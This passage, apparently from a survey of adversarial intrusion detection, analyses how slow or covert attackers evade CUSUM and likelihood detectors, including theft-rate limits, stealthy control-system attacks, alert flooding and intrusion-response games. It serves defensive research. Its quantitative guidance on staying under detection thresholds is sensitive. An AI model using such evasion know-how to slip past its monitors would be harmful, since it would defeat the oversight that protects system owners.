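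*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) covers how to validate a retrained network detector before putting it into service. Its review of earlier research includes a self-updating malware detector that got worse as it retrained on unverified labels. This resembles gradual poisoning without an attacker. The moving-centre detector also labels its own training data, by treating whatever it accepts as normal, and a poisoner chooses points that make those labels as misleading as possible.

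These findings support the older warning that unverified updates can weaken a detector, and extend it to systems much more complex than a centre and a radius. They do not show how much data a deliberate attacker would need to control. Kloft and Laskov's range of 5.5% to 15.2% comes from one detector, one set of web traffic and 20 exploits. The calculation behind it also assumes that the detector uses an average, so a neural network that updates itself could be easier or harder to poison.

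## Slow attacks against detectors that accumulate evidence

A patient intruder can steal very little at a time instead of tampering with the detector's training data. This works well against a detector that judges each hour separately. A detector that adds up evidence over many hours may still catch him, because even a slight change in behaviour shows up in a long enough record. How much he can steal depends on how fast the evidence grows compared with the amount he takes.

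### How evidence adds up

Suppose 10% of an honest user's logins fail, mostly because of mistyped passwords, and 20% fail when an intruder is using the account to try other machines. One failed login is weak evidence of an attack, because it is only twice as probable under the attack as under normal behaviour. A successful login is 0.89 times as probable. If logins are independent, the ratios for a series of logins multiply, so their natural logarithms add. Each failure adds 0.693 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.118.

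During the attack, the sum rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044 per login. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the attack from normal behaviour. If an observation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) under the attack and *q*(*x*) under normal behaviour, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When no attack is under way, the sum tends to fall, here by about 0.037 per login.

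The divergence shrinks faster than the change in behavior. If the intruder halves the increase in the failure rate, so that it reaches only 15%, *D* drops from 0.044 to 0.012. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving the average by *m* gives *D* = *m*²/2, so halving the change leaves a quarter of the evidence per observation. An intruder who works at half the speed for twice as long therefore takes the same amount and leaves half as much evidence in total.

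### The CUSUM test

The defender does not know when an attack will start. If she added up the evidence from the day the user joined the company, months of honest logins would push the sum far below zero, and an intruder could work for a long time before it became positive again. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. After each observation,

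new sum = max(0, old sum + ln(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))),

and the detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*. Starting from zero, one failed login brings the sum to 0.69, two successful ones reduce it to 0.46, and another failure raises it to 1.15.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The usual way to state the trade-off is to fix *g*, the required mean time between false alarms, and then minimise the average delay before an alarm when the attack starts at the worst possible moment. For CUSUM, this is a moment when the sum is at zero. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, review the two classical results. Moustakides proved that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay for the same *g*. Lorden showed that as *g* becomes large, the delay approaches

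ln(*g*)/*D*.

In the login example, raising *g* from 1,000 to 1,000,000 logins makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but only doubles the detection delay, from about 156 logins to about 311.

### An attacker who chooses the size of the change

Lorden's result assumes that the attack stays the same as *g* grows. An intruder who knows *g* can make a smaller change when *g* is larger, and the formula then fails. For very small changes it gives delays much longer than *g*, which cannot be right, because a defender who ignored the data and raised an alarm once every *g* hours would never be more than *g* hours late.

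Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens instead. They model the observations as Brownian motion, which is the continuous version of adding up random noise. Under normal behaviour it wanders without a trend, and the attacker adds a steady drift *m*. If time runs in hours, *m* is the hourly change in units of the noise's hourly standard deviation, and *D* is *m*²/2 per hour. Exact formulas exist for CUSUM in this model:

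time between false alarms = 2(e^*h* − *h* − 1)/*m*²

delay = 2(*h* + e^(−*h*) − 1)/*m*²

The defender sets the first expression equal to *g* and solves for *h*. The second expression then gives the delay. Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as the drift times the delay, which is the total amount the attacker adds before the alarm. The table shows the results for *g* = 1,000,000 hours.

| Drift *m* | Threshold *h* | Delay by Lorden's formula | Exact delay | Damage |
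|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 2,760 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 276,000 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.0033 | 2.2 | 2.5 million | 233,000 | 768 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 28 million | 564,000 | 564 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 2.8 billion | 937,000 | 94 |

Slowing down helps the attacker at first, because the delay grows faster than the drift shrinks. The damage peaks at a drift of about 0.0033. Below that, the delay is already a large fraction of *g* and cannot grow much more, so reducing the drift further reduces the amount stolen.

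Against a drift of 1, the detector can wait to raise an alarm until the recent observations are about 500,000 times as probable under the attack as under normal behaviour. At the peak, it has to raise an alarm when they are only about nine times as probable.

Ramtin and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on *gm*². If *gm*² grows without limit, the delay is close to 2 ln(*gm*²)/*m*², which resembles Lorden's formula. If it settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of *g*, for example 56% when *m* is 1/√*g*. If it goes to zero, the delay approaches *g*, so the detector takes as long to notice a real attack as to raise a false alarm. They call an attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to *g*. The damage is greatest, of order √*g*, when the drift is of order 1/√*g*. When the exact formulas are maximised numerically, the damage peaks at about 0.77√*g*, with a drift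 of about 3.3/√*g* and a delay of about 23% of *g*.

### What the limit means for a data thief

Suppose a user's hourly uploads vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 MB, and treat this variation as Brownian noise. If a company monitors 1,000 such users and sets *g* to 1,000,000 hours for each, it gets about one false alarm every six weeks.

An intruder who adds 10 MB an hour is caught after about a day, having taken 240 MB. A detector with the same false-alarm rate but no memory would need about 11,500 hours on average to catch him, so accumulating evidence makes detection much faster. If he adds 1 MB an hour, he lasts nine weeks and takes 1,500 MB. In theory, he would take the most by adding 0.033 MB an hour, which would total about 7,700 MB over nearly 27 years. Hardly any intruder would wait that long, so at this setting that total is better read as an upper limit than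 as a forecast.

The peak becomes more realistic if the defender tolerates more false alarms. With *g* at 1,000 hours, the company gets one false alarm an hour, and the intruder does best by adding about 1 MB an hour. He goes undetected for ten days on average and takes about 240 MB. Compared with this setting, the earlier one makes false alarms a thousand times rarer but raises the largest possible theft by a factor of 32.

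The largest theft is also proportional to the noise. If the defender could halve the unexplained variation in uploads, perhaps by accounting for each user's working hours, she would halve the theft without adding any false alarms. Halving the theft by lowering *g* instead would quadruple the false alarms.

Real logs consist of separate records, so the sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold. The overshoot rules out exact formulas in most cases. In the discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the overshoot becomes negligible as the attacker's change shrinks, under conditions they verify for bell-curve and exponential data. The attacker is then covert if *g* × *D* stays bounded. For exponentially distributed traffic and a *g* of 1,000,000 observations, the most damaging increase is about a third of one per cent.

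They also let the harm per observation be proportional to *D*^*ρ*, with *ρ* between 0 and 1, and find that the greatest total harm is of order *g*^(1−*ρ*). Data theft has *ρ* = 1/2, because *D* grows with the square of the amount taken. If harm were proportional to *D*, the total would be roughly ln(*gD*), which is larger for larger changes, so going slowly would not help the attacker. Nor would it help if small doses did nothing, as with a pipe that bursts only above a certain pressure.

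### The square-root law

Researchers studying covert communication had already found the same pattern. In their setting, a sender wants to transmit a message without a listener noticing the transmission. Under the square-root law, the amount of information he can hide grows only with the square root of the number of symbols he sends.

The law follows from how evidence adds up. Each observation gives the listener *D* of evidence on average, so *n* observations give her *nD*, and the sender has to hold this total below some fixed limit to keep her unsure. If he shifts each observation by *m*, then *D* is *m*²/2, so *m* can be at most a constant divided by √*n*. The total shift, *nm*, is therefore at most a constant times √*n*, which means that a sender who transmits for four times as long can hide only twice as much.

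Radio signals often add power to the background noise without shifting its average. If the noise has a power of 1, *D* is then about a quarter of the square of the added power. The power per symbol must again shrink as 1/√*n*. Since a weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, the number of hidden bits grows as √*n*.

Most of this research assumes that the listener knows when a transmission would begin. Ramtin and colleagues drop that assumption, and the square root then applies to *g*, the defender's setting for false alarms, instead of *n*. An intruder therefore gets no additional allowance for each month he stays.

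### When the detector is set for the wrong attack

These formulas assume that the defender knows the attacker's drift, because CUSUM needs the probabilities under the attack to update its sum. In practice she has to guess. If she sets the detector for a drift of *m* and the intruder adds *a*, the sum changes on average by

*ma* − *m*²/2

per hour. When *a* is less than half of *m*, this is negative, so the sum tends to fall even while the intruder is stealing. Only a run of unusual noise will then raise an alarm.

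Extending the Brownian calculation to wrong guesses gives the delays below, in hours. The noise is again 10 MB and *g* is 1,000,000 hours.

| Intruder adds per hour | Detector set for 10 MB | Detector set for 1 MB | Detector set for 0.033 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 24 | 89 | 650 |
| 1 MB | 113,000 | 1,500 | 6,600 |
| 0.033 MB | 929,000 | 652,000 | 233,000 |

A detector set for 10 MB an hour would take about 13 years to catch an intruder who takes 1 MB an hour. A detector set for 0.033 MB an hour limits the expected theft to about 7,700 MB at any steady rate, even if the defender doesn't know the rate. But it needs 27 days to catch an intruder who takes 10 MB an hour, and by then he has taken 6,500 MB.

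The defender can avoid much of this problem by running all three detectors at once. To keep the total number of false alarms the same, she would triple *g* for each. The delay for the fast thief would rise only from 24 hours to about 26, while the limit on the slow theft would rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

CUSUM also needs a fixed description of normal behaviour, which a detector that keeps retraining doesn't have. Suppose the detector set for 1 MB an hour recalculates the user's average from the last 1,000 hours. The intruder's own uploads gradually raise that average, so the evidence against him peaks after about 500 hours and then declines. Ignoring noise, the peak is roughly 1.25, well below the threshold of 8.5.

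### One verdict after many observations

*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies detectors that collect a fixed number of observations and judge them all together. The attacker chooses a probability distribution from a given set, and the defender receives *n* independent observations from it. The attacker's payoff is the probability of being taken for an honest user, minus a penalty that depends on the chosen distribution. The defender tries to minimise a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms.

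They prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium in which the defender compares the likelihood ratio of the whole series with a threshold. As *n* grows, her error falls exponentially, at the same rate as if the attacker always used the distribution he would prefer if there were no detector. With enough observations she would almost certainly catch him whichever distribution he chose, so he has no reason to disguise his attack by choosing another.

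This result requires that the attacker cannot look too normal, meaning that every distribution available to him must fall on the attack side of a test designed to recognise the one with the lowest cost to him. Two numerical examples show why. In both, each observation is 0 or 1, and honest users produce a 1 half of the time.

In one example, the attacker can choose to produce a 1 anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, and faces no penalty at 80%. The best test for distinguishing 50% from 80% sets its threshold at about 66%, below the attacker's minimum of 70%. The error falls by about 5% with each additional observation, as predicted.

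In the other example, the attacker's range is 60% to 90%, and 90% carries no penalty. A test designed for 90% would set its threshold at about 73%, so he can stay below it. The largest penalty for disguise is 0.9 and avoiding detection is worth 1, so disguise can be worthwhile. The error then falls at a rate of about 0.032 per observation, instead of the predicted 0.111. Ignoring constant factors, the error after 100 observations is about 4% instead of 0.0015%.

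Hu and colleagues also extend their game to repeated observations. Their proactive detector updates a belief with each new message, allowing for the attacker's expected distortion. In a simulation with 15 observations, both the proactive detector and the passive one, which does not account for tampering, approached perfect detection. Compared with a detector that faces no attacker, the passive one was slower to reach a high detection rate, and the proactive one was slower to reach a low false-alarm rate. In a 20-round simulation, the attacker's best strategy moved back towards undisguised behaviour, much as in Yasodharan and Loiseau's result.

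They illustrate the game with 25,193 connection records from KDD Cup 1999, a public data set from a simulated US Air Force network. They use a single feature, whether a login failed, which it did in about 97% of the intrusions and 29% of the normal connections. This is an easy case because one login provides, on average, over 20 times as much evidence as in the example with failure rates of 10% and 20%, and because nearly half of the records are attacks. An intruder with a stolen password would produce few or no failed logins.

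These games give more hopeful results for the defender than the covert-attack model of Ramtin and colleagues because the attacker is less free to approach normal behaviour. Yasodharan and Loiseau exclude normal behaviour from his options, and Hu and colleagues penalise him for departing from his original behaviour. In the covert-attack model, he can come as close to normal as he likes, and the only drawback is a slower attack.

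A real thief often has a deadline, which sets a minimum speed, but that speed may be too low to help the defender. Someone who wants 100 MB within 100 hours must add 1 MB an hour to the user's uploads. Over the whole theft, the detector accumulates evidence of 0.5 on average, far below the threshold of 8.5.

Yasodharan and Loiseau leave open the case where the defender can choose how many observations to collect. They do not know whether the standard sequential test would still be her best strategy against an attacker who adapts to it.

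### Attacks on control systems

In a factory or power plant, a controller reads sensors and adjusts pumps, valves or motors. Engineers usually know the physics well enough to predict each reading. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the *innovation*. Without an attack, the innovations are pure noise. An attack can make them drift, and a defender can look for that drift the same way as for a slow theft.

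Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, consider an attacker who can push the physical system, falsify its sensor readings, or both. They measure how detectable the attack is by the expected log-likelihood ratio of the innovations over its whole duration, which is the total Kullback-Leibler divergence. The attacker chooses the attack that best balances the harm to the controller's performance against this divergence and the effort of pushing the system.

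An attacker who can both push the system and falsify its readings may leave no evidence. If he raises the water in a tank by 10 cm and makes the sensor read 10 cm too low, the readings match the predictions, and a detector that relies on them gains no evidence however long it runs. The false reading has to cancel the effect of the push at every moment, and Zhou and Hu derive the exact condition for this. They also show that, in a system whose dynamics stay constant, a planned attack that only falsifies readings always leaves evidence. An attack that only pushes the system may leave none if it affects something the sensors do not measure. To detect either kind of hidden attack, the defender would need another measurement that the attacker cannot falsify.

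How well a detector catches a slow attack also depends on which test it uses. The common chi-squared test sums the squares of the innovations over a recent window. Squaring removes the sign, so small pushes in the same direction no longer add up. If an attack shifts the sum of the innovations over a window of 100 readings by one standard deviation, it raises the chi-squared total by only about 0.07 standard deviations. With 10,000 readings, the same one-standard-deviation shift raises the total by about 0.007. Zhou and Hu point out that in the continuous limit this test cannot detect a drift, whereas a likelihood-based test can.

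They simulated their attacks on one- and two-dimensional systems, using 25,000 random runs to estimate the harm and the evidence. On the one-dimensional system, the optimised attacks did more harm than random noise or a sine wave and were harder to detect. An attack that responded to the readings as they came in did more harm than one planned in advance. But the controller did not account for the possibility of an attack, and they measured average evidence rather than how often a working detector would have raised an alarm.

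In a final experiment, the defender learns exactly what the attack was after each round and adjusts the controller as if that attack were a permanent part of the system. The attacker then designs a new attack against the adjusted controller. The defender's adjustments partly offset the harm, but the attacks and the harm to the system both kept growing from round to round. Zhou and Hu suggest that the contest may never settle into a stable equilibrium.

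This is a single numerical example without a proof, and its defender always reacts one round late. Such delayed reactions can fail to settle even in a game that has an equilibrium. If the analyst with two servers always inspected the one raided the night before, the intruder would switch servers every night and she would never catch him.

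## When to attack, when to inspect and when to respond

A CUSUM detector with a fixed threshold is equally sensitive at all hours, but the harm from an attack often depends on when it happens. Poison in a city's water reaches more people at breakfast than at three in the morning. An attacker who can choose when to strike will wait for the most harmful time, so the defender may do better with a low threshold at dangerous times and a high one at others.

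### A threshold for each period

Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, treat the timing of attacks as a Stackelberg game. They divide the day into periods, and the damage from an undetected attack depends on the period. The defender commits to a threshold for every period. The attacker knows these thresholds, chooses when to start, and continues until the detector raises an alarm. The defender's loss is the sum of the damage before detection, the cost of investigating false alarms, and a cost for each threshold change. Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*, also let the attacker choose the type of attack, such as which chemical to use.

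Each threshold has a detection delay. If the delay is three periods, the detector catches any attack that began at least three periods earlier. Lowering the threshold in the morning can therefore expose an attack that began during the night.

With ten possible thresholds and 144 periods, there are 10^144 schedules, too many to compare one by one. Ghafouri and colleagues instead set a bound *P* on the damage and find the lowest-cost schedule under which no attack can exceed it. They repeat the search for other bounds and choose the schedule with the lowest sum of *P* and cost. Only a limited number of bounds are worth trying, because the damage from any attack is the sum of *D* over consecutive periods.

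To find the cheapest schedule for a given bound, they use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period and reuses the answers it has already found. Earlier thresholds affect the remaining periods only through the most recent threshold, since changing it costs money, and the age *m* of the oldest attack that could still be undetected. If the defender chooses a threshold with delay *δ*, that age becomes

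min(*δ*, *m* + 1)

in the next period. The program rules out any schedule under which the oldest undetected attack has already done more damage than *P*.

Suppose a day has four periods, in which an undetected attack does damage of 1, 5, 5 and 1. A sensitive detector setting catches an attack in the period when it begins, but its false alarms cause a loss of 2 per period. A lax setting catches it one period later, and its false alarms cause a loss of 0.5 per period. Each change of setting adds a loss of 0.5.

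| Bound on damage | Cheapest schedule | Cost of false alarms and changes | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive, sensitive, sensitive, lax | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | Lax, sensitive, lax, lax | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | Lax all day | 2 | 12 |

The best schedule uses the sensitive setting only in the second period. An attack that began then under the lax setting would do damage of 10. Damage per period is just as high in the third period, but an attack that begins then continues into the quiet fourth period and does only 6. Using the sensitive setting whenever demand was high would add a period of false alarms without reducing the damage from the worst attack.

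The computing time grows polynomially with the number of periods, but exponentially with the number of attack types, because the program has to track a separate age for each type.

### Contaminated water

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the method on water-quality readings that a US utility had collected every ten minutes for six weeks. Neural networks predicted each reading from the others, and a CUSUM detector added up the prediction errors. The researchers simulated contamination at six strengths by enlarging the readings' deviations from their averages. Damage grew with the strength of the contamination and with the demand for water at the time. They set the cost of a false alarm at 10 and the cost of changing the threshold at 1.

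| | Best fixed threshold | Best schedule of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's best starting time | Shortly after 7 am | Shortly after 7 pm |
| Time until detection | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Damage | 144 | 120 |
| Cost of false alarms and changes | 78.45 | 67.72 |
| Total loss | 222.45 | 187.72 |

The schedule reduced the total loss by about 16% and lowered both the damage and the other costs. When changing the threshold cost 13.5 or more, a fixed threshold was best.

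Over 42 simulated days, the average loss under the schedule was 195.83, about 4% more than predicted. The simulation used all six weeks of data, including the two-thirds used to train the neural networks, so it is weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on new readings.

Burst pipes can also contaminate water, but at random times. Thresholds designed only for attacks did almost as well as the best possible ones when random faults and attacks had equal weight. Thresholds designed for the mixture did much worse when only attacks counted. A fault in the middle of the night does little harm even if the detector misses it for a while, but an attacker will find any weak spot in the busy hours.

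The game assumes a known detection delay, estimated for each threshold by averaging 1,000 simulations. Real delays vary, so an attacker would run some risk from the start. The schedule also depends only on the time, so a strange reading at 2 am does not make the defender any more watchful at 3 am.

### Retaking a resource without knowing who holds it

Some intrusions set off no alarms. FlipIt, a game that van Dijk and colleagues introduced in 2013, models the stealthy takeover of a single resource, such as a server. As Ghafouri and colleagues describe it, each player benefits in proportion to how long they control the resource. Either player can seize it at any time, but each move reduces that player's payoff, and neither sees when the other has moved. The defender has to decide how often to reinstall the server without knowing whether anyone has broken in.

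A short calculation shows how the timing of her moves matters. Suppose she reinstalls the server every Sunday at midnight. An attacker who knows this breaks in again a few minutes later and controls the server for almost the whole week, at the price of one break-in. Now suppose she reinstalls it at random moments, still once a week on average, so that the time since the last reinstallation tells him nothing about the next. If he breaks in at regular intervals of *x* weeks, he controls the server for a share

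(1 − e^(−*x*))/*x*

of the time. One break-in a week gives him 63%, and he needs about ten a week to reach 95%. If break-ins are expensive, he may decide that the server is not worth it.

Random timing is safer only if the attacker can learn the defender's schedule. An attacker who breaks in once a week without knowing the schedule would control the server half the time on average if she reinstalled it every seven days, compared with 63% under the random rule, because he benefits from the occasional long gaps between random reinstalls.

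### Flooding the analysts

Alarms are useful only if someone reads them, and an attacker can try to prevent this by producing too many. Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Two Can Play That Game*, studied such attacks on a method for scheduling analysts, developed with the US Army Research Laboratory. The method used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to decide when to call in extra staff. The program had trained on randomly arriving alerts, and the researchers wanted to know how it would cope with an attacker.

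In their model, 1,919 alerts arrive in an average hour and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920. Without extra staff, they would need about 1,000 hours to clear a backlog of 1,000 alerts. The defender can call in up to ten more analysts in any hour, with a budget of 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. The attacker has a budget of extra alerts and decides how many to trigger each hour. The attacker sees the backlog and both budgets, while the defender sees only the backlog and her own budget. This makes the model a *partially observed stochastic game*, a game over many steps in which the players' actions change the situation and at least one player cannot see all of it.

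The defender wants to keep the longest average wait in the two weeks as short as possible, and anything over four hours is unacceptable. An attacker therefore needs to cause very long waits in only one hour, and he can prepare for this by making the defender use up her budget early.

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the fixed scheduling program. To their surprise, the attacker could not overwhelm the analysts as long as its budget was smaller than the defender's. They also proved that one defender strategy in the game guarantees a certain result against any attacker, and concluded that the program had probably learned a strategy close to that one.

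They then found a weakness in one of the assumptions. The defender has to hire each extra analyst for at least 15 minutes, which is enough for 60 inspections, and the program had trained against an adversary who also sent alerts in batches of 60. An attacker who could send smaller batches made the defender waste her budget. For example, if ten extra alerts make her call in an analyst, those ten alerts use up 60 of her inspections. Once her budget had run out, he could make the backlog as long as he liked.

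After the researchers retrained the program with examples of this attack, it resisted the attack, and a new search found no other harmful one. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, especially since the first search had also failed. The model also measures only how long alerts wait. A real attacker would probably flood the analysts to hide an intrusion among the false alarms, but the game includes no intrusion.

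### An intrusion as a stopping game

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, include the intrusion in the game and let the defender act on her suspicions. Their game has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion in progress, and the end of the game. In each 30-second step, both players simultaneously choose "stop" or "continue". The terms come from optimal stopping, the mathematics of deciding when to take an action that changes or ends a process.

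The attacker can choose "stop" twice, first to begin the intrusion and then to end it. The defender can choose it seven times in the experiments, each time taking a defensive action, in a fixed order from mild to severe. She first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses and drops traffic that triggers alerts, and finally blocks all traffic from outside, which ends the game. An intrusion also has a 1/(2*l*) chance of failing in each step, where *l* is the number of actions she has left, so the chance rises from 7% when she has all seven to 50% when she has one.

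The defender sees only the priority-weighted number of alerts that the intrusion detection program Snort produces in each step. The attacker sees the alerts, her own past actions, and whether an intrusion is in progress. Her payoff in each step depends on what both players do.

| Situation | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| No intrusion, and she does nothing | 0 |
| No intrusion, and she takes an action | −2/*l* |
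| Intrusion continues, and she does nothing | −1 |
| Intrusion continues, and she takes an action | 20/*l* |
| Attacker ends the intrusion | 0 |

These values are experimental settings, not estimates of a real company's costs. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains even when the defender needlessly disrupts her own customers. Unlike the attacker in the single-round game of Dritsoula and colleagues, he can increase her losses from false alarms by waiting while she wastes actions. These payoffs fit an attacker seeking disruption better than one seeking to steal data.

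### How the defender updates her belief

The defender's *belief*, *b*, is the probability that an intrusion is in progress, given all the alerts she has seen and actions she has taken. It starts at zero. In each step she updates it, first for what the attacker may have done since the last step and then for the new alerts.

Let *s* be the probability that an attacker who is outside begins an intrusion, and *c* the probability that an existing intrusion continues. Before she looks at the alerts, the weight on an intrusion is

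*u* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*s*

and the weight on no intrusion is

*w* = (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*).

If *f*(*o* | 1) is the probability of seeing *o* alerts during an intrusion, and *f*(*o* | 0) the probability of seeing them otherwise, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

*uf*(*o* | 1) / (*uf*(*o* | 1) + *wf*(*o* | 0)).

Suppose her belief is 10%, an outside attacker begins with probability 5%, and an existing intrusion continues with probability 80%. Then *u* is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, and *w* is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Suppose also that a burst of alerts occurs in 30% of steps during an intrusion and in 5% of other steps. If she sees a burst, her new belief is

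0.125 × 0.30 / (0.125 × 0.30 + 0.855 × 0.05) ≈ 47%.

A second burst raises her belief to 83%. If the first step had been quiet, her belief would have stayed close to 10%, because the lack of alerts lowers it about as much as the chance of a new break-in raises it.

CUSUM also adds up evidence from one observation to the next, but it does not use *s* or *c*. To calculate a belief, the defender needs to know how the attacker behaves as well as what an attack looks like.

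### Why the best responses are thresholds

Consider a defender who looks only one step ahead and expects any intrusion to continue. Taking an action gives her 20*b*/*l* − 2(1 − *b*)/*l* on average, and doing nothing gives her −*b*. Acting is better when

*b* > 2/(22 + *l*).

The advantage of acting rises steadily with her belief, so for each number of actions left there is a single belief at which she should switch to acting. That belief is 6.9% when she has seven actions left and 8.7% when she has one.

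A defender who plans further ahead also has to consider that each action she takes leaves her one fewer for later, and that the last one cuts off her customers. Hammar and Stadler prove that her best response to any attacker strategy is still a set of thresholds on her belief that an intrusion is under way, one for each number of remaining actions, and that the threshold rises as she runs out of actions. The proof requires high alert counts to be relatively more likely during an intrusion, so that more alerts always mean a higher belief. The distributions they fitted to their data met this condition in almost all of about 72 million checks.

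The attacker's best response also uses thresholds, but they apply to the probability that the defender is about to act. He waits outside while that probability is high, and if he is already inside, he leaves once it becomes too high.

These results describe the best response to a known opponent, but in equilibrium the players generally have to randomise. If the defender always acted when her belief reached 50%, an attacker who could see her belief would stay until then and leave in that same step. The strategies that Hammar and Stadler found replace each sharp threshold with a probability of acting that rises with belief, much as a random threshold does in the upload example.

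### Learning an equilibrium by self-play

The thresholds make the game much easier to solve, because only seven numbers are needed to specify a best response for the defender and 14 for the attacker. Hammar and Stadler find these numbers by *fictitious self-play*. In each round, each player learns a best response to the other's current strategy, then adopts a random mixture of all the best responses learned so far. Averaging over past rounds keeps the players from endlessly reacting to each other's latest move, like the analyst who always inspected the server that the intruder had raided the night before.

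To learn a best response, the program changes all of a player's thresholds at once by small random amounts, simulates the game with these changes and with the opposite ones, and moves the thresholds in the direction that did better. It repeats this 50 times per round.

The researchers measured progress by *exploitability*, the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed the same. Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. It fell to a small value after about 100 rounds, and a full run of 500 rounds took about five hours. A general self-play method that does not use thresholds converged much more slowly.

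The game's small size also helps. Hammar and Stadler compare it with an earlier intrusion game that had many more states and had to be replaced with a smaller, fully observed model before a good defence could be estimated.

### Simulation and emulation

The alert probabilities came from an emulation, a virtual copy of a company network with 31 devices that ran real software. Simulated customers used the servers while an attacker ran commands chosen at random from a list of scans, password-guessing attacks and known exploits. Hammar and Stadler recorded the alerts in 23,000 steps and fitted one distribution to the steps with an intrusion and another to those without. They used these distributions in the simulation to train the players, then tested the resulting strategies in the emulation.

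Two fixed rules served as baselines for the learned defence. One acted on any alert, and the other acted once Snort had dropped 100 packets. The learned defence improved during training, while both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted. Intrusions lasted an average of two steps, or about a minute, under the learned defence and three steps under the Snort rule.

Under the rule that reacted to any alert, the average was close to zero, but this rule usually took all seven actions before an intrusion had begun, and it blocked more customer traffic than any other. The learned defence blocked the most attack traffic and slightly more customer traffic than the Snort rule.

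The strategies performed almost as well in the emulation as in the simulation, which Hammar and Stadler take as a reason to expect similar results in a real network. The agreement shows that two fitted distributions describe the emulated network well enough for this purpose. However, the data for those distributions came from the same emulation, so the test does not show how the defence would perform in a network with different customers or software.

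The attacker in these tests also chose only when to begin and end. He could not switch to quieter commands when the defender became suspicious, and his commands produced the same distribution of alerts whether he had just arrived or had been inside for an hour. An intruder with a stolen password might produce so few alerts that the defender's belief would barely rise. Hammar and Stadler planned to give both players a wider choice of actions in later work.

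### When the assumptions about the attacker are wrong

Few real attackers can read the defender's alerts. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), an earlier version of the work, justifies assuming that they can on the grounds that the defence should also hold against attackers with inside information. As in the zero-sum single-round games, the defender's equilibrium payoff is a lower limit on what she could achieve against an attacker who knows less.

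The limit may be quite pessimistic. In the 2023 solution, the attacker does best when the defender's belief is about 25%, because she is then uncertain enough to make mistakes but has not yet begun to use up all her actions. An attacker who sees every alert can calculate her belief and act at that moment, whereas one who doesn't would have to guess. Against the second kind of attacker, the defender could probably act less often and disrupt fewer customers, but the experiments did not measure by how much.

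The other assumption, that the defender knows the attacker's strategy (*s* and *c* above), works in her favour. She uses the strategy to update her belief, but in practice nobody tells her what it is. Suppose the attacker begins an intrusion with probability 5% per step, but she thinks it is 0.1%. If her belief starts at zero and the other numbers are the same as in the example, successive bursts of alerts have very different effects.

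| Bursts in a row | Belief if she assumes 5% | Belief if she assumes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 66% | 3% |
| 3 | 91% | 15% |
| 4 | 98% | 46% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |

If she acts once her belief reaches 50%, the mistake delays her response from the second burst to the fifth. If she assumed that the attacker would never begin, her belief would stay at zero whatever she saw.

Because the game is zero-sum, the defender's strategy in an exact equilibrium guarantees her at least the equilibrium payoff, even if the attacker departs from his own equilibrium strategy and her belief is therefore wrong. But self-play finds only an approximate equilibrium. The guarantee also depends on the alert distributions and the payoffs, so it no longer applies if an attacker produces fewer alerts than the intrusions in the training data.

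A defender can also try to correct her model as she goes. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), has a chapter on this approach, which Hammar calls online learning with adaptive conjectures. A conjecture is a player's working model of something unknown, such as the opponent's strategy, and the player revises it as observations come in. The defender who assumed 0.1% would notice more bursts of alerts than she expected and raise her estimate.

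This works well if the models she considers include the true one. If they don't, her model is *misspecified*, and learning may lead to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics that Hammar also uses. In such an equilibrium, each player does as well as possible according to his or her own model, and that model fits the resulting observations at least as well as any other the player considers. Suppose the defender considers only attackers who begin with the same probability in every step, but the real attacker begins only when her belief is low. The model that fits best will have roughly his average rate. She will then underestimate the danger when she feels safe and overestimate it when she is suspicious, and more data will not correct the error.

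## Intrusion campaigns as paths through a network

In Hammar and Stadler's game, an intrusion is either in progress or not. The game treats an intruder who has just entered through a web server the same as one who has reached the customer database, although the defender has much less time to stop the second. Other models include the intruder's location by representing the network as a graph and the campaign as a path through it, so the defender can plan where to look as well as when.

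### From a network to a graph

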